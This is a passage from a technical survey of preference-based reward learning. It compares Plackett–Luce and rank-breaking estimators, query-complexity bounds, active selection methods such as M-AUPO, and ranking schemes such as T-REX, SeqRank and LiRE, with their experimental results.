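If rank-breaking ignores the dependence between pairs, the full Plackett–Luce likelihood should make better use of the same answers. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that it does as the number of answers approaches infinity. The proof assumes that a fixed list of $d$ features describes each response, that its reward is a weighted sum of those features, and that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model. The learner estimates the $d$ weights.

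Both methods converge on the true weights as the number of rankings grows. The full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, so with enough data its estimates vary less around the true weights. In a simulation with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, it had a smaller error than rank-breaking, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

Their variance formulas imply that, if the responses are all about equally good and each has its own free score, rank-breaking needs about 6% more rankings of four responses than the full likelihood does for the same precision, or 14% more rankings of nine. The increase approaches a third for very long lists, but it is modest at the lengths people actually rank.

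Rank-breaking can also be safer when the Plackett–Luce model is wrong. In the example with the near-duplicate answers, the full likelihood scored the blunt answer too low. If we split the same rankings into pairs, A beats B half the time, and both answers get the same score.

On the other hand, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites work by Xu and Kankanhalli showing that both models become fragile when preferences are nearly certain. They prove that the Plackett–Luce model on lists is less sensitive to this than Bradley–Terry. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time, so Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores. If A's rate against B rises to 99.9%, the model must raise A's score by 2.3, and it then predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, up from 50%.

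Neither method makes up for a poor choice of responses to rank. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which fitting the scores and then always giving the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. The dataset rarely includes one of the responses, so its estimated score is unreliable and can be the highest by chance. A *pessimistic* policy, which scores each response by the lowest reward compatible with the data, avoids this failure. The example uses comparisons, but Zhu and colleagues note that the same failure occurs with rankings.

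### Do longer rankings reduce the number of queries?

A ranking of nine trajectories contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one would expect a learner to need fewer rankings of nine than single comparisons. For several years, theoretical work on learning from human feedback did not show this. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the full likelihood, the bound on the error after $T$ rankings of $K$ trajectories is proportional to $K^2\sqrt{d/T}$, which gets worse as the rankings get longer. Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) and Thekumparampil and colleagues (2024) studied learners that choose which questions to ask. Their bounds on the error of the predicted rewards are proportional to $K^3 d/\sqrt{T}$, which makes the bound for rankings of nine about 91 times the bound for pairwise comparisons.

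The growth with $K$ comes from the proofs and can't reflect how useful rankings are. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a learner with a ranking of nine responses can discard seven and keep an ordinary comparison, so a longer ranking never has to make the result worse. Zhu and colleagues say that their own bound is probably loose, and the same paper's bound for rank-breaking neither grows nor shrinks as $K$ increases.

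Statisticians who study ranking had already found a gain in a simpler setting, where each item has its own score and there are no features or prompts. Saha and Gopalan let the learner choose which $K$ items to show in each query, out of $n$ in total. The goal is an order in which any misplaced pair differs by less than $\epsilon$. If the rater ranks the top $m$ of the $K$ items, the learner needs on the order of

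$$\frac{n}{m\,\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{n}{\delta}$$

queries to succeed with probability $1-\delta$, and they prove that no algorithm which treats all items alike can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A full ranking has $m = K$, so the number of queries falls in proportion to $K$. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) cites a similar result by Jang and colleagues (2017) for the task of finding the best few items.

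The gain depends on the rater ordering the items. If the rater only names a winner, $m = 1$, and Saha and Gopalan's formula gives the same number of queries for a set of nine as for a pair. The rater would read nine items instead of two, but each answer would teach the learner no more, to within a constant factor. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* finds that the number of such choices needed scales as $1 + 1/m$, where $m$ is now the size of the set. Taken at face value, this factor falls from 1.5 for pairs to 1 for very large sets, so larger sets reduce the number of choices by at most a third. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) finds that the advantage of larger sets over pairs depends on how hard the particular problem is.

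*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) shows that naming only the winner can be much worse than this. In its setting, raters see all the items in every query, and their errors can follow any of a broad family of distributions, not only the Gumbel. The learner may misorder two items only if their scores differ by less than $\epsilon$. Learning from full rankings takes on the order of $V/\epsilon^2$ queries, where $V$ is an upper limit on the variance of the errors. Learning from winners alone takes on the order of $V/(P_{\min}\epsilon^2)$, where $P_{\min}$ is the chance that the least popular item comes first. Both results hold up to logarithmic factors, with matching lower bounds for the hardest cases.

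$P_{\min}$ is never more than $1/K$ and is often far less. For four items with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 under the Plackett–Luce model, the worst one wins about 3% of the time, so the factor is 31. The learner has to wait for bad items to win before it can tell them apart. Alovisetti and colleagues explain why Saha and Gopalan's result for winners looked so much milder. Saha and Gopalan measured the difference between two items by $e^s$ instead of $s$, which makes any two bad items nearly equal, so confusing them adds little error. Their measure may be more relevant for training a policy that should only produce good responses. For Alovisetti and colleagues' stricter measure, it is still an open question how the number of queries changes between these extremes, when the rater orders only the top few.

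### Choosing what to rank: the M-AUPO algorithm

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) shows that longer rankings also help in the setting of Zhu and colleagues, which has prompts, features and a policy to train. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner receives a random prompt with $N$ candidate responses and chooses at most $K$ of them for a rater to rank. After the last round, the learner outputs a policy. The measure of success is the *suboptimality gap*, the average difference in true reward between the best response to a prompt and the policy's response.

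Their algorithm is called M-AUPO, for "Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization". It keeps a current estimate of the $d$ weights and a $d \times d$ matrix $H_t$ that records which feature differences raters have already judged. For two responses $a$ and $a'$ with features $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(a')$, the quantity

$$u^2(a,a') = \big(\phi(a)-\phi(a')\big)^{\top} H_t^{-1} \big(\phi(a)-\phi(a')\big)$$

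is large if the two differ in a way that earlier rankings have hardly covered. Let $p$ be the current estimate of the chance that $a$ beats $a'$. In the rank-breaking version, the algorithm rates a set $S$ of responses by

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{2|S|} \sum_{a,a' \in S} p(1-p)\, u^2(a,a').$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two responses look equally good and about 0.05 when one has a 95% chance of winning, so the algorithm favors responses whose comparisons are hard to predict. Because $f(S)$ sums over pairs but divides by the number of responses, it roughly measures how much information the learner gains per response the rater reads.

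A round goes as follows:

1. The prompt arrives, and the algorithm finds the pair of responses with the highest $f$.
2. It adds the response that raises $f$ the most, then the next, and stops when it has $K$ responses or when any addition would lower $f$. Checking every possible subset would take far too long.
3. The rater ranks the chosen set $S_t$.
4. The algorithm adjusts its weights by a small step for each pair in the ranking (or for each place, if it uses the Plackett–Luce loss). It doesn't refit all the earlier rankings, so a round late in training costs no more than an early one.
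5. It adds the newly judged differences to $H_t$.

After the last round, the policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

Lee and colleagues prove that the suboptimality gap is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|S_t|}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors and a further term that shrinks faster as $T$ grows. The proof turns on the selection rule. The policy's loss on a prompt depends on how uncertain the learner is about one pair, the best response and the response the policy picks. Call that uncertainty $u_t$. The algorithm could have shown the rater this very pair, and it chose a set with an $f$ at least as high, so constants aside $u_t^2$ is at most $f(S_t)$. The ranking of $S_t$ removes about $|S_t| f(S_t)$ of uncertainty in total. Since there are only $d$ unknown weights, the amounts removed over all rounds can't add up to much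 more than $d$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t u_t \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{1}{|S_t|}}\;\sqrt{\sum_t |S_t|\,u_t^2} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{1}{|S_t|}}\;\sqrt{d} .$$

The error in the estimated weights contributes another factor of $\sqrt d$, which gives the bound. The first square root shrinks as the sets get larger.

For the rank-breaking version, the faster-shrinking term is $d^2 e^{6B}/T$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the weight vector, and the theorem takes $B$ to be at least 1. With $B = 1$, five features and constants ignored, this term exceeds the main one until $T$ reaches about 4 million times $K$. The theorem therefore describes the very long run, and whether longer rankings help within a realistic budget has to be tested by experiment.

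Lee and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, no algorithm can get the gap below the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. If every set has $K$ responses, their upper bound becomes $d/\sqrt{TK}$, which is larger than this lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt K$. So in the worst case, longer rankings reduce the number of queries needed to reach a given gap, at least in proportion to $K$ and at most in proportion to $K^2$.

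### Experiments with simulated raters

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on synthetic data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses per prompt. The gap after 200 rounds fell steadily as they raised the maximum length from 2 to 3, 5, 7 and 10.

They then used two collections of real text. TREC-DL has 100 candidate answers to each question, and NECTAR has seven. The language model Gemma-2B turned each answer into 2,048 features, and the algorithm ran for 20,000 rounds on 5,000 prompts from each collection. Longer rankings again helped, up to seven answers, the longest tested.

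These experiments used no human rankings. In the experiments on real text, a reward model built on the language model Mistral-7B ranked the answers, and its scores also served as the true reward. The results therefore show that the algorithm can learn more from longer rankings when they come from a rater whose accuracy does not fall as the list grows. They do not account for the possibility that people may rank nine answers less carefully than two.

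The table gives the suboptimality gap at the end of training for M-AUPO and three other ways of choosing responses. Thekumparampil and colleagues designed the DopeWolfe algorithm for a single prompt. "Uniform" picks responses at random. "Best and reference" always compares two responses, the current favourite and a random one. The other methods rank five responses per round in the synthetic test and up to three on the real text. Lee and colleagues rescaled the results for real text, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

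| Method | Synthetic, Plackett–Luce loss | Synthetic, rank-breaking | TREC-DL | NECTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Best and reference | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The comparison with random choice is the most informative, because raters read about the same amount under both methods. Choosing the responses well instead of at random cut the gap from 0.07 to 0.02 in the synthetic test and from 0.29 to 0.22 on TREC-DL. DopeWolfe, which was designed for a single prompt, did slightly better than M-AUPO in a separate single-prompt test.

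DopeWolfe and random choice also improved as the rankings got longer. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier bound for DopeWolfe, which grows with $K$, is loose.

Rank-breaking did better than the full likelihood here, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. This is probably because M-AUPO has to average over all the rankings a rater might give when it chooses a set under the Plackett–Luce loss, and Lee and colleagues approximated this average with five random samples. Rank-breaking doesn't need this average. It was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds for 200 rounds with $K = 10$, compared with 6.9 seconds for the full likelihood.

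When the limit was high, the algorithm showed fewer responses than it was allowed to. The rank-breaking version could show up to 50 of the 100 synthetic responses but chose 22 on average. On NECTAR, it could show all seven answers but chose an average of 4.8. Past a certain point, another response adds less than the average response already in the set, even if the rater never gets tired.

### Counting responses read instead of queries

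All these results are measured by the number of queries, but a query with more responses takes more work. After 200 rounds of the synthetic test, a rater who ranks ten responses at a time has read 2,000 responses, while a rater who compares pairs has read 400. Lee and colleagues plot the gap against rounds, so their curves don't show which rater taught the learner more for the same amount of reading.

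Their upper bound suggests an answer. With $K$ responses in every round it equals

$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\frac{T}{K}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}},$$

and $TK$ is the total number of responses read. A thousand rankings of four and two thousand comparisons both involve 4,000 responses, and they have the same bound. This is an inference from the formula and not a result that Lee and colleagues state. It means that their theorem guarantees fewer queries but no gain per response read. Saha and Gopalan's formula has the same property, since the number of queries falls in proportion to $K$ while each full ranking takes $K$ times the reading of a single item.

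The lower bound would also allow the amount raters read to fall by up to a factor of $K$, but this looks too optimistic under the Plackett–Luce model. Hajek and colleagues imagine an oracle that reveals the rater's noisy impression of every item. These impressions contain everything in the ranking and more, yet the error in the scores still depends on the total number of items raters have read. The information in a ranking of $K$ items therefore grows at most in proportion to $K$. Hajek and colleagues measure the error in the scores, not the loss of a policy, but their argument suggests that Lee and colleagues' upper bound depends on $K$ in the right way and that the lower bound is too low.

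Bounds of this kind ignore constant factors, however, and here the constant is worth having. Hajek and colleagues derive a second limit on the accuracy of any unbiased estimate, which for a fixed amount of reading contains the factor

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\ell}\right)^{-1}.$$

The factor equals 4 for pairs, 2.1 for rankings of four and 1.5 for rankings of nine, and it never drops below 1. The full likelihood approaches this limit as data accumulate, if the items are about equally good and the raters' lists overlap evenly. The table lists the number of separate comparisons that one ranking replaces, calculated from this factor. The figures for rank-breaking follow from Zhu and colleagues' variance formula under the same conditions.

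| Length of ranking | Pairs it contains | Comparisons it replaces, full likelihood | Comparisons it replaces, rank-breaking | Gain per response read, full likelihood | Gain per response read, rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Very long | – | – | – | 4 | 3 |

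So the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are worth about 11 or 12 independent comparisons. Ranking still saves reading, since 12 separate comparisons would involve 24 responses instead of nine. Small rankings provide most of the gain, and going from pairs to rankings of four nearly doubles the information the learner gets from each response.

Ranking is slightly less efficient than separate comparisons if the rater's effort goes into deciding rather than reading. Sorting nine responses can take 19 two-way decisions, and the resulting ranking replaces at most 12.3 separate comparisons, or about 0.65 per decision. For four responses, it replaces 3.8 comparisons and takes up to five decisions, or 0.77 per decision. Both figures are below the one comparison per decision that separate comparisons give, because the rater judges the same responses repeatedly, and misjudging a response early on affects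 every pair that includes it. Ranking therefore suits long responses that take minutes to read and seconds to judge, but not short clips that a rater can take in at a glance.

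## Building a ranked list from two-way questions

To rank nine responses at once, a rater has to keep all nine in mind. A program can take over most of that work by showing the rater two responses at a time and working out the order from the answers. It assumes that preferences are *transitive*, so if the rater prefers A to B and B to C, it assumes the rater prefers A to C and skips that question.

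### Sorting by binary insertion

*Binary insertion* adds trajectories one at a time to a list that is already in order. Suppose the robot with the cup has made seven attempts, ranked from first to seventh, and now makes an eighth. The rater compares the new attempt with the fourth. If the new one is better, the rater compares it with the second, and if it is worse than the second, with the third. The new attempt has eight possible places, counting both ends of the list, and each answer rules out half of those that remain, so three answers are always enough to place it.

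Placing the second attempt takes one answer, the third and fourth take at most two each, and the fifth to eighth take at most three each. The full list therefore takes at most 17 answers, or about 15.6 on average if the attempts arrive in random order, and it gives the order of all 28 pairs. Specifying the order of eight items takes $\log_2 8! \approx 15.3$ bits, so no method can guarantee finding it with fewer than 16 two-way answers.

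Longer lists yield more pairs per answer. Eight attempts give 1.6. Ranking a hundred attempts takes at most 573 answers and gives 4,950 pairs, or 8.6 per answer.

Finding only the best of $N$ trajectories takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all. A knockout tournament needs $N-1$, because each comparison eliminates one candidate, so finding the best of eight takes seven. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends comparisons that involve the best of a larger set when human labels are scarce, but it gives the upper limit for finding the best of $N$ as $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, which is actually the number of rounds in the tournament.

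### An early test with a dozen trajectories

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) showed in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a deep network can learn a lot from very few ranked trajectories. Their algorithm, T-REX, starts from recordings of a task, ranked from worst to best. For each Atari game they used 12 recordings of a partly trained agent, which make 66 pairs. T-REX gets more training examples by cutting a short clip from each recording in a pair and labelling the clip from the higher-ranked recording as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good game has dull stretches, but about 6,000 labelled pairs of clips were enough to train a reward model.

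A policy trained on the learned reward beat the best of the 12 recordings in seven of eight games, but scored zero in the eighth, Hero. In Breakout it scored 221 points, compared with 32 for the best recording. In Qbert it scored 32,346, compared with 800, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which didn't happen in any of the recordings.

The rankings in these tests came from the games' true scores. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking without a rater. They recorded simulated robots learning to move and assumed that later recordings were better than earlier ones. The resulting policies were mostly about as good as those trained on true rankings. This works only when someone has recorded a learner that improves over time, so for most tasks people still have to provide the ranking.

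### SeqRank: one question for each new trajectory

In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) use SeqRank, a method that produces only a partial order. The rater compares each new trajectory with just one earlier trajectory, which is the previous one in *sequential comparison* and the best one so far in *root comparison*.

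The average yield of root comparison is easy to work out. If trajectories arrive in random order, the $n$th is the best so far with probability $1/n$. In that case it beats the previous best and, by transitivity, everything else, so one answer gives $n-1$ pairs. Otherwise the answer gives one pair. The average is

$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\cdot 1 = 2\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big),$$

which approaches 2 as the sequence grows. Sequential comparison gives extra pairs only while the trajectories keep getting better or keep getting worse. Hwang and colleagues put its long-run average at 1.39 pairs per answer. (Counting the unbroken runs directly gives $2(e-2)$, or 1.44. Their derivation treats the trajectories after a break as a fresh random order, which they aren't quite.)

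| Method, for eight trajectories | Answers | Pairs in known order | Pairs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sequential comparison | 7 | 9.5 on average | 1.4 |
| Root comparison | 7 | 10.6 on average | 1.5 |
| Knockout | 7 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Binary insertion | at most 17 | 28 | at least 1.6 |

Hwang and colleagues tested their two methods against separate pairwise comparisons, using the same number of answers from simulated raters who never made mistakes. On five locomotion tasks, root comparison raised the average reward by 29.0% and sequential comparison by 10.3%. Nearly two thirds of the 29.0% comes from one task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, whose reward rose from 354 to 729. On six manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, root comparison raised the average success rate from 66% to 82%, a relative gain of 25.0%. Sequential comparison gained only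 1.2%.

They also ran a study in which 35 people trained a simulated running robot. Five of them trained it from scratch with 200 answers. In this group, root comparison beat separate pairs by 47.7% and sequential comparison beat them by 38.6%, though five people are too few for precise estimates. The other 30 gave only 20 answers each, to fine-tune models that simulated raters had already trained. Satisfaction ratings out of five were 2.20 for separate pairs, 3.00 for sequential comparison and 3.93 for root comparison. Participants found it convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite so far, which they had already watched.

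Hwang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to place a block on a target. After 800 answers, the arm succeeded in 34.4% of attempts with separate pairs, 41.0% with sequential comparison and 50.5% with root comparison. The policy had first been trained in a simulator, but the reward model was trained from scratch.

Other researchers have kept the two-way answer and changed what the rater looks at. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) showed people two groups of trajectories, for example one from a cautious robot and one from a fast robot. It reports that this was 17.8% more effective than comparing single trajectories. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an expert evaluation in which an interactive display of many trajectories yielded 86.7% more preferences than the usual pairwise screen. That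 figure doesn't measure how much a reward model learned from the preferences.

### LiRE: full lists with ties

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build complete lists by binary insertion. Their method, LiRE, allows ties. If the rater considers a new segment equal to one in the list, the new segment joins that one's group and the search ends. With about nine groups in the list, placing each new segment took about two answers. LiRE then trains the reward model on every pair in the list, including the ties. This produced 11.3 pairs per answer, compared with 2.2 for SeqRank in the same tests.

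The setting is *offline*, meaning the learner works from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything new. Choi and colleagues had to build their own test data because on popular offline benchmarks a policy can do well even when the reward is wrong or constant. They used simulated raters and eight manipulation tasks.

They changed the preference formula as well as the questions. The Bradley–Terry model uses $e^{\hat R(\tau)}$, and LiRE uses the sum itself, kept positive:

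$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{\hat R(\tau^1)}{\hat R(\tau^1) + \hat R(\tau^2)} .$$

This linear formula spreads out the scores of the best segments. The table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately, using success rates averaged over the eight tasks after 500 answers. Training on the true reward gives 86%.

| Source of the pairs | Bradley–Terry formula | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
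| Separate pairs | 40% | 54% |
| SeqRank, sequential comparison | 50% | 62% |
| LiRE's ranked lists | 46% | 75% |

Much of LiRE's reported gain therefore depends on the formula. With Bradley–Terry, its full lists did slightly worse than SeqRank's partial ones. But the reward models may have needed more training. When Choi and colleagues trained for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300, Bradley–Terry reached 57% with separate pairs and 75% with ranked lists.

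In a small test with human feedback, one author gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the success rate was 38% for separate pairs, 41% for SeqRank and 78% for LiRE. With the linear formula, the rates were 43%, 74% and 91%. The results point the same way as the simulations, but the only rater knew which method was supposed to win.

Because Choi and colleagues had a full list, they could also train on the whole order instead of splitting it into pairs. The pairwise loss did better on most tasks and averaged 75% after 500 answers, against 67% for the listwise loss. Almost all of that difference comes from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where the pairwise loss reached 79% and the listwise loss 18%. The listwise loss did better on two sweeping tasks. It was also a simplified loss that modelled only which segment comes first and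 assigned the groups evenly spaced target scores. The result therefore favours rank-breaking but is little evidence of how well the full Plackett–Luce likelihood would do.

### Why inferred pairs can help

LiRE trains on 11 pairs for every answer the rater gives, but each answer supplies at most 1.58 bits, the maximum for a two-way question that allows ties. The other pairs are inferred from the rater's answers, so they add no information, and any reward model that fits the answers also fits the inferred pairs.

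Pairs whose order can be inferred from the other pairs can still affect training. Suppose five trajectories are ranked from best to worst, all their scores start at zero, and the training data contain only the four pairs of neighbours. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the winner's score up by 0.5 and the loser's down by 0.5. The middle three trajectories each win one pair and lose one, so their pushes cancel. The total pushes, from best to worst, are 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, which leaves the middle three tied after one update. With all ten pairs, the totals are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so one update puts all five in order. Training on the neighbouring pairs alone would eventually produce the same order, but neural networks are rarely trained to convergence.

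The choice of which pairs to compare also matters. A hundred separate pairs show which trajectory won each comparison, but they give no direct evidence on how the winner of one pair compares with the winner of another. A sorted list connects all the trajectories. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a graph whose points are responses. Some links come from human comparisons, and others from similarities that a pretrained language model already captures. The paper treats a trained reward model as if it compared two distant responses by following a path of links between them. If that is roughly right, the reward model makes many transitive inferences by itself, and the choice of comparisons matters more than writing out the implied pairs. The paper's experiments compared responses that a language model generated by branching from shared beginnings.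 Models trained this way won 65% of match-ups with the baselines on average, over three language tasks.

As a further reason, Choi and colleagues point out that a long list roughly indicates how strong each preference is, because the top segment is many places above the bottom one but only one place above the second. A list makes strength much easier to learn, but their claim that a model trained on separate pairs can't learn it is overstated for a neural network, which shares what it learns across similar segments. The experiments with SeqRank and LiRE don't show how much each of these effects contributes, because switching from separate pairs to a list both changes the questions and adds the inferred pairs.

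### Fewer trajectories

Using more answers to find each trajectory's exact place in the list leaves fewer for new trajectories. A hundred answers cover 200 segments with separate pairs, 101 with SeqRank and about 47 with LiRE.

Choi and colleagues worried about this loss of variety, so by default they start a new list after every 100 answers. To test the effect of list size, they divided 500 answers into lists of different sizes and trained with the linear formula. The results suggest the worry was unnecessary, at least for the two tasks they tried.

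| Answers per list | Button press | Lever pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate pairs) | 37% | 70% |
| 10 | 54% | 70% |
| 50 | 71% | 93% |
| 100 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 (one list) | 78% | 99% |

One long list did best on both tasks. Each task is narrow, so a few dozen segments may well show most of what matters. Ranking is harder for language models because people normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt needs its own list. Seventeen comparisons can either rank eight responses to one prompt or cover one pair of responses for each of 17 prompts. A model that has to handle every kind of request may need varied prompts more than an exact ranking.

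### How one wrong answer spreads

Suppose the robot's eighth attempt is the best, but the rater slips on the first question and says that the attempt ranked fourth is better. The next two answers are correct and place the new attempt just below the fourth. It now ranks below four attempts it should beat, so one wrong answer has produced four wrong pairs. A slip on the second question would have produced two wrong pairs, and a slip on the third, one.

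But a correct answer can also settle several pairs at once. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the first seven attempts are in the right order. For a new attempt that belongs at either end of the list, the expected number of wrong pairs is $0.1 \times (4+2+1) = 0.7$ out of seven, or 10%, the same as if the rater had judged all seven pairs separately. For an attempt that belongs in the middle, it is only about 6%.

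So sorting bunches the wrong pairs together, though it doesn't necessarily raise their share. The reward model is trained on four pairs in which the same good attempt loses, and nothing in the data contradicts them. Binary insertion skips any question whose answer the list already implies, so a later answer can't expose the mistake. The remedy is to use some questions to double-check neighbours in the list, as in Gu and Xu's analysis of noisy sorting.

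In root comparison, the number of wrong pairs depends on the direction of the error. If an average clip wrongly beats the best of 50, the program ranks it above all 50, and about half of those pairs are wrong. If a new best clip wrongly loses, only one pair is wrong.

The experiments suggest that learners tolerate a fair number of wrong answers. Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the answers at random, and on the lever task LiRE with 30% wrong answers still did better than separate pairs with none. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also hired crowd workers to compare the Atari recordings, six to a pair. The majority verdicts were right for only 63% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best recording in five of eight games, two fewer than with true rankings.

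Transitivity can also fail without anyone making a mistake, if the answers come from people with different goals. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf holds fruit but is full, the top one holds cooked meals, and the bottom one has plenty of room but holds toys. Suppose one person ranks the shelves, from best to worst, as bottom, top, middle, and another ranks them as middle, bottom, top. The first says the top shelf is better than the middle, and the second says the middle is better than the bottom. A program that pools these two answers and assumes transitivity will rank the top shelf above the bottom, although both people prefer the bottom.

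A list should therefore come from one person, or at least from people who want the same thing. The method in that paper asks one person for each complete ranking and treats the population as a mixture of several rewards. It chooses the next set of trajectories based on how much information the ranking is expected to give about both the rewards and the share of people who hold each one. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable even for pairwise comparisons with a single reward, so the method picks one question at a time. This shortcut isn't guaranteed to come close to the best sequence, but researchers widely use it because it works well in practice.

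### Which pairs to compare

A designer who doesn't need a complete order can choose the pairs freely. The comparisons form a graph, with a point for each trajectory and a line for each pair a rater compares. Sequential comparison produces a chain, and root comparison produces something closer to a star, with many lines meeting at the best trajectories.

The shape affects how errors build up. Suppose eight trajectories are about equally good, each has its own free score, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a fixed number of answers, the variance of an estimated score difference, averaged over all pairs, is three times as large with a chain, and 1.75 times as large with a star, as with answers spread evenly over all 28 pairs. In a chain, the estimated difference between the two ends is the sum of seven noisy estimates. This may partly explain why root comparison did better than sequential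 comparison on the real robot, although the simulated raters in Hwang and colleagues' other tests made no errors.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, extend this kind of calculation to the policy that comes out of training. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With $n$ answers, they prove upper and lower bounds on the suboptimality gap (including a penalty for straying from the original model) that are both proportional to

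$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction in the model's parameters, and $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is its generalised inverse. The matrix $I$ measures how much the policy's behaviour depends on each direction. A good set of pairs therefore gives information about the directions the policy depends on most. The exact matrices depend on the best policy, which nobody has yet, so Han and colleagues calculate them from the original model instead. They prove that this makes little difference if the original model is close to the best policy.

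In a simulation with 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, the pairs their method chose gave a gap 4% to 44% smaller than the pairs chosen by Mukherjee and colleagues' method. Comparing the responses that the original model was most likely to give worked poorly. They also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on half of a public collection of 160,800 comparisons. When GPT-4.1 judged the model's responses, they won more often if their method had chosen the half than if the choice was arbitrary.

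Recent studies disagree about whether the two items in a pair should be close in quality. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated noisy comparisons of 100 items. Their best method pairs items afresh after each round, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and favours pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs recovered the items' values more accurately, but needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do so. Quicksort, which treats every answer as correct much as binary insertion does, performed so poorly that they left it out of their charts.

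Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found the opposite for training language models. For each prompt, they chose two responses from a pool written by 30 models and had another language model judge them. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for each way of choosing pairs. The middle column averages four tests of the fine-tuned model, and the last column comes from a test of reward models.

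| Choice of pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Comparing 5,000 to 10,000 pairs that differed clearly gave better fine-tuned models than comparing 60,000 random pairs. Random pairs were much more competitive for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that reward models benefit from variety.

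The two studies measure different things. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos want to recover the value of every item, and comparisons between close items separate neighbours. A language model in training needs clear examples of better and worse responses, and a judge's verdict on two nearly equal ones is mostly noise. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also give unreliable answers when two items have almost nothing in common, so very large differences may not be ideal for human raters either. Binary insertion tends to end with the closest comparisons, so it helps that LiRE lets a rater who sees no difference declare a tie and end the search.

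Choosing each pair based on earlier answers usually helps. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) proves that its adaptive method needs as few comparisons as possible, up to constant factors, to find the best option in each context. With neural networks, the difficulty is estimating what the learner doesn't yet know. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier work on choosing pairs by information gain used only small reward models, such as linear ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, says researchers have not fully studied how well the usual approximations work for deep networks.

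Adaptive questions also make people wait. In binary insertion, each question depends on the rater's previous answer, and a Swiss tournament pauses after every round. Raters can still work at the same time if each has a separate list. Han and colleagues avoid the wait by choosing every pair before collecting any answers, which suits companies that send comparisons to raters in large batches.

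## Labels on single actions in games and robot control

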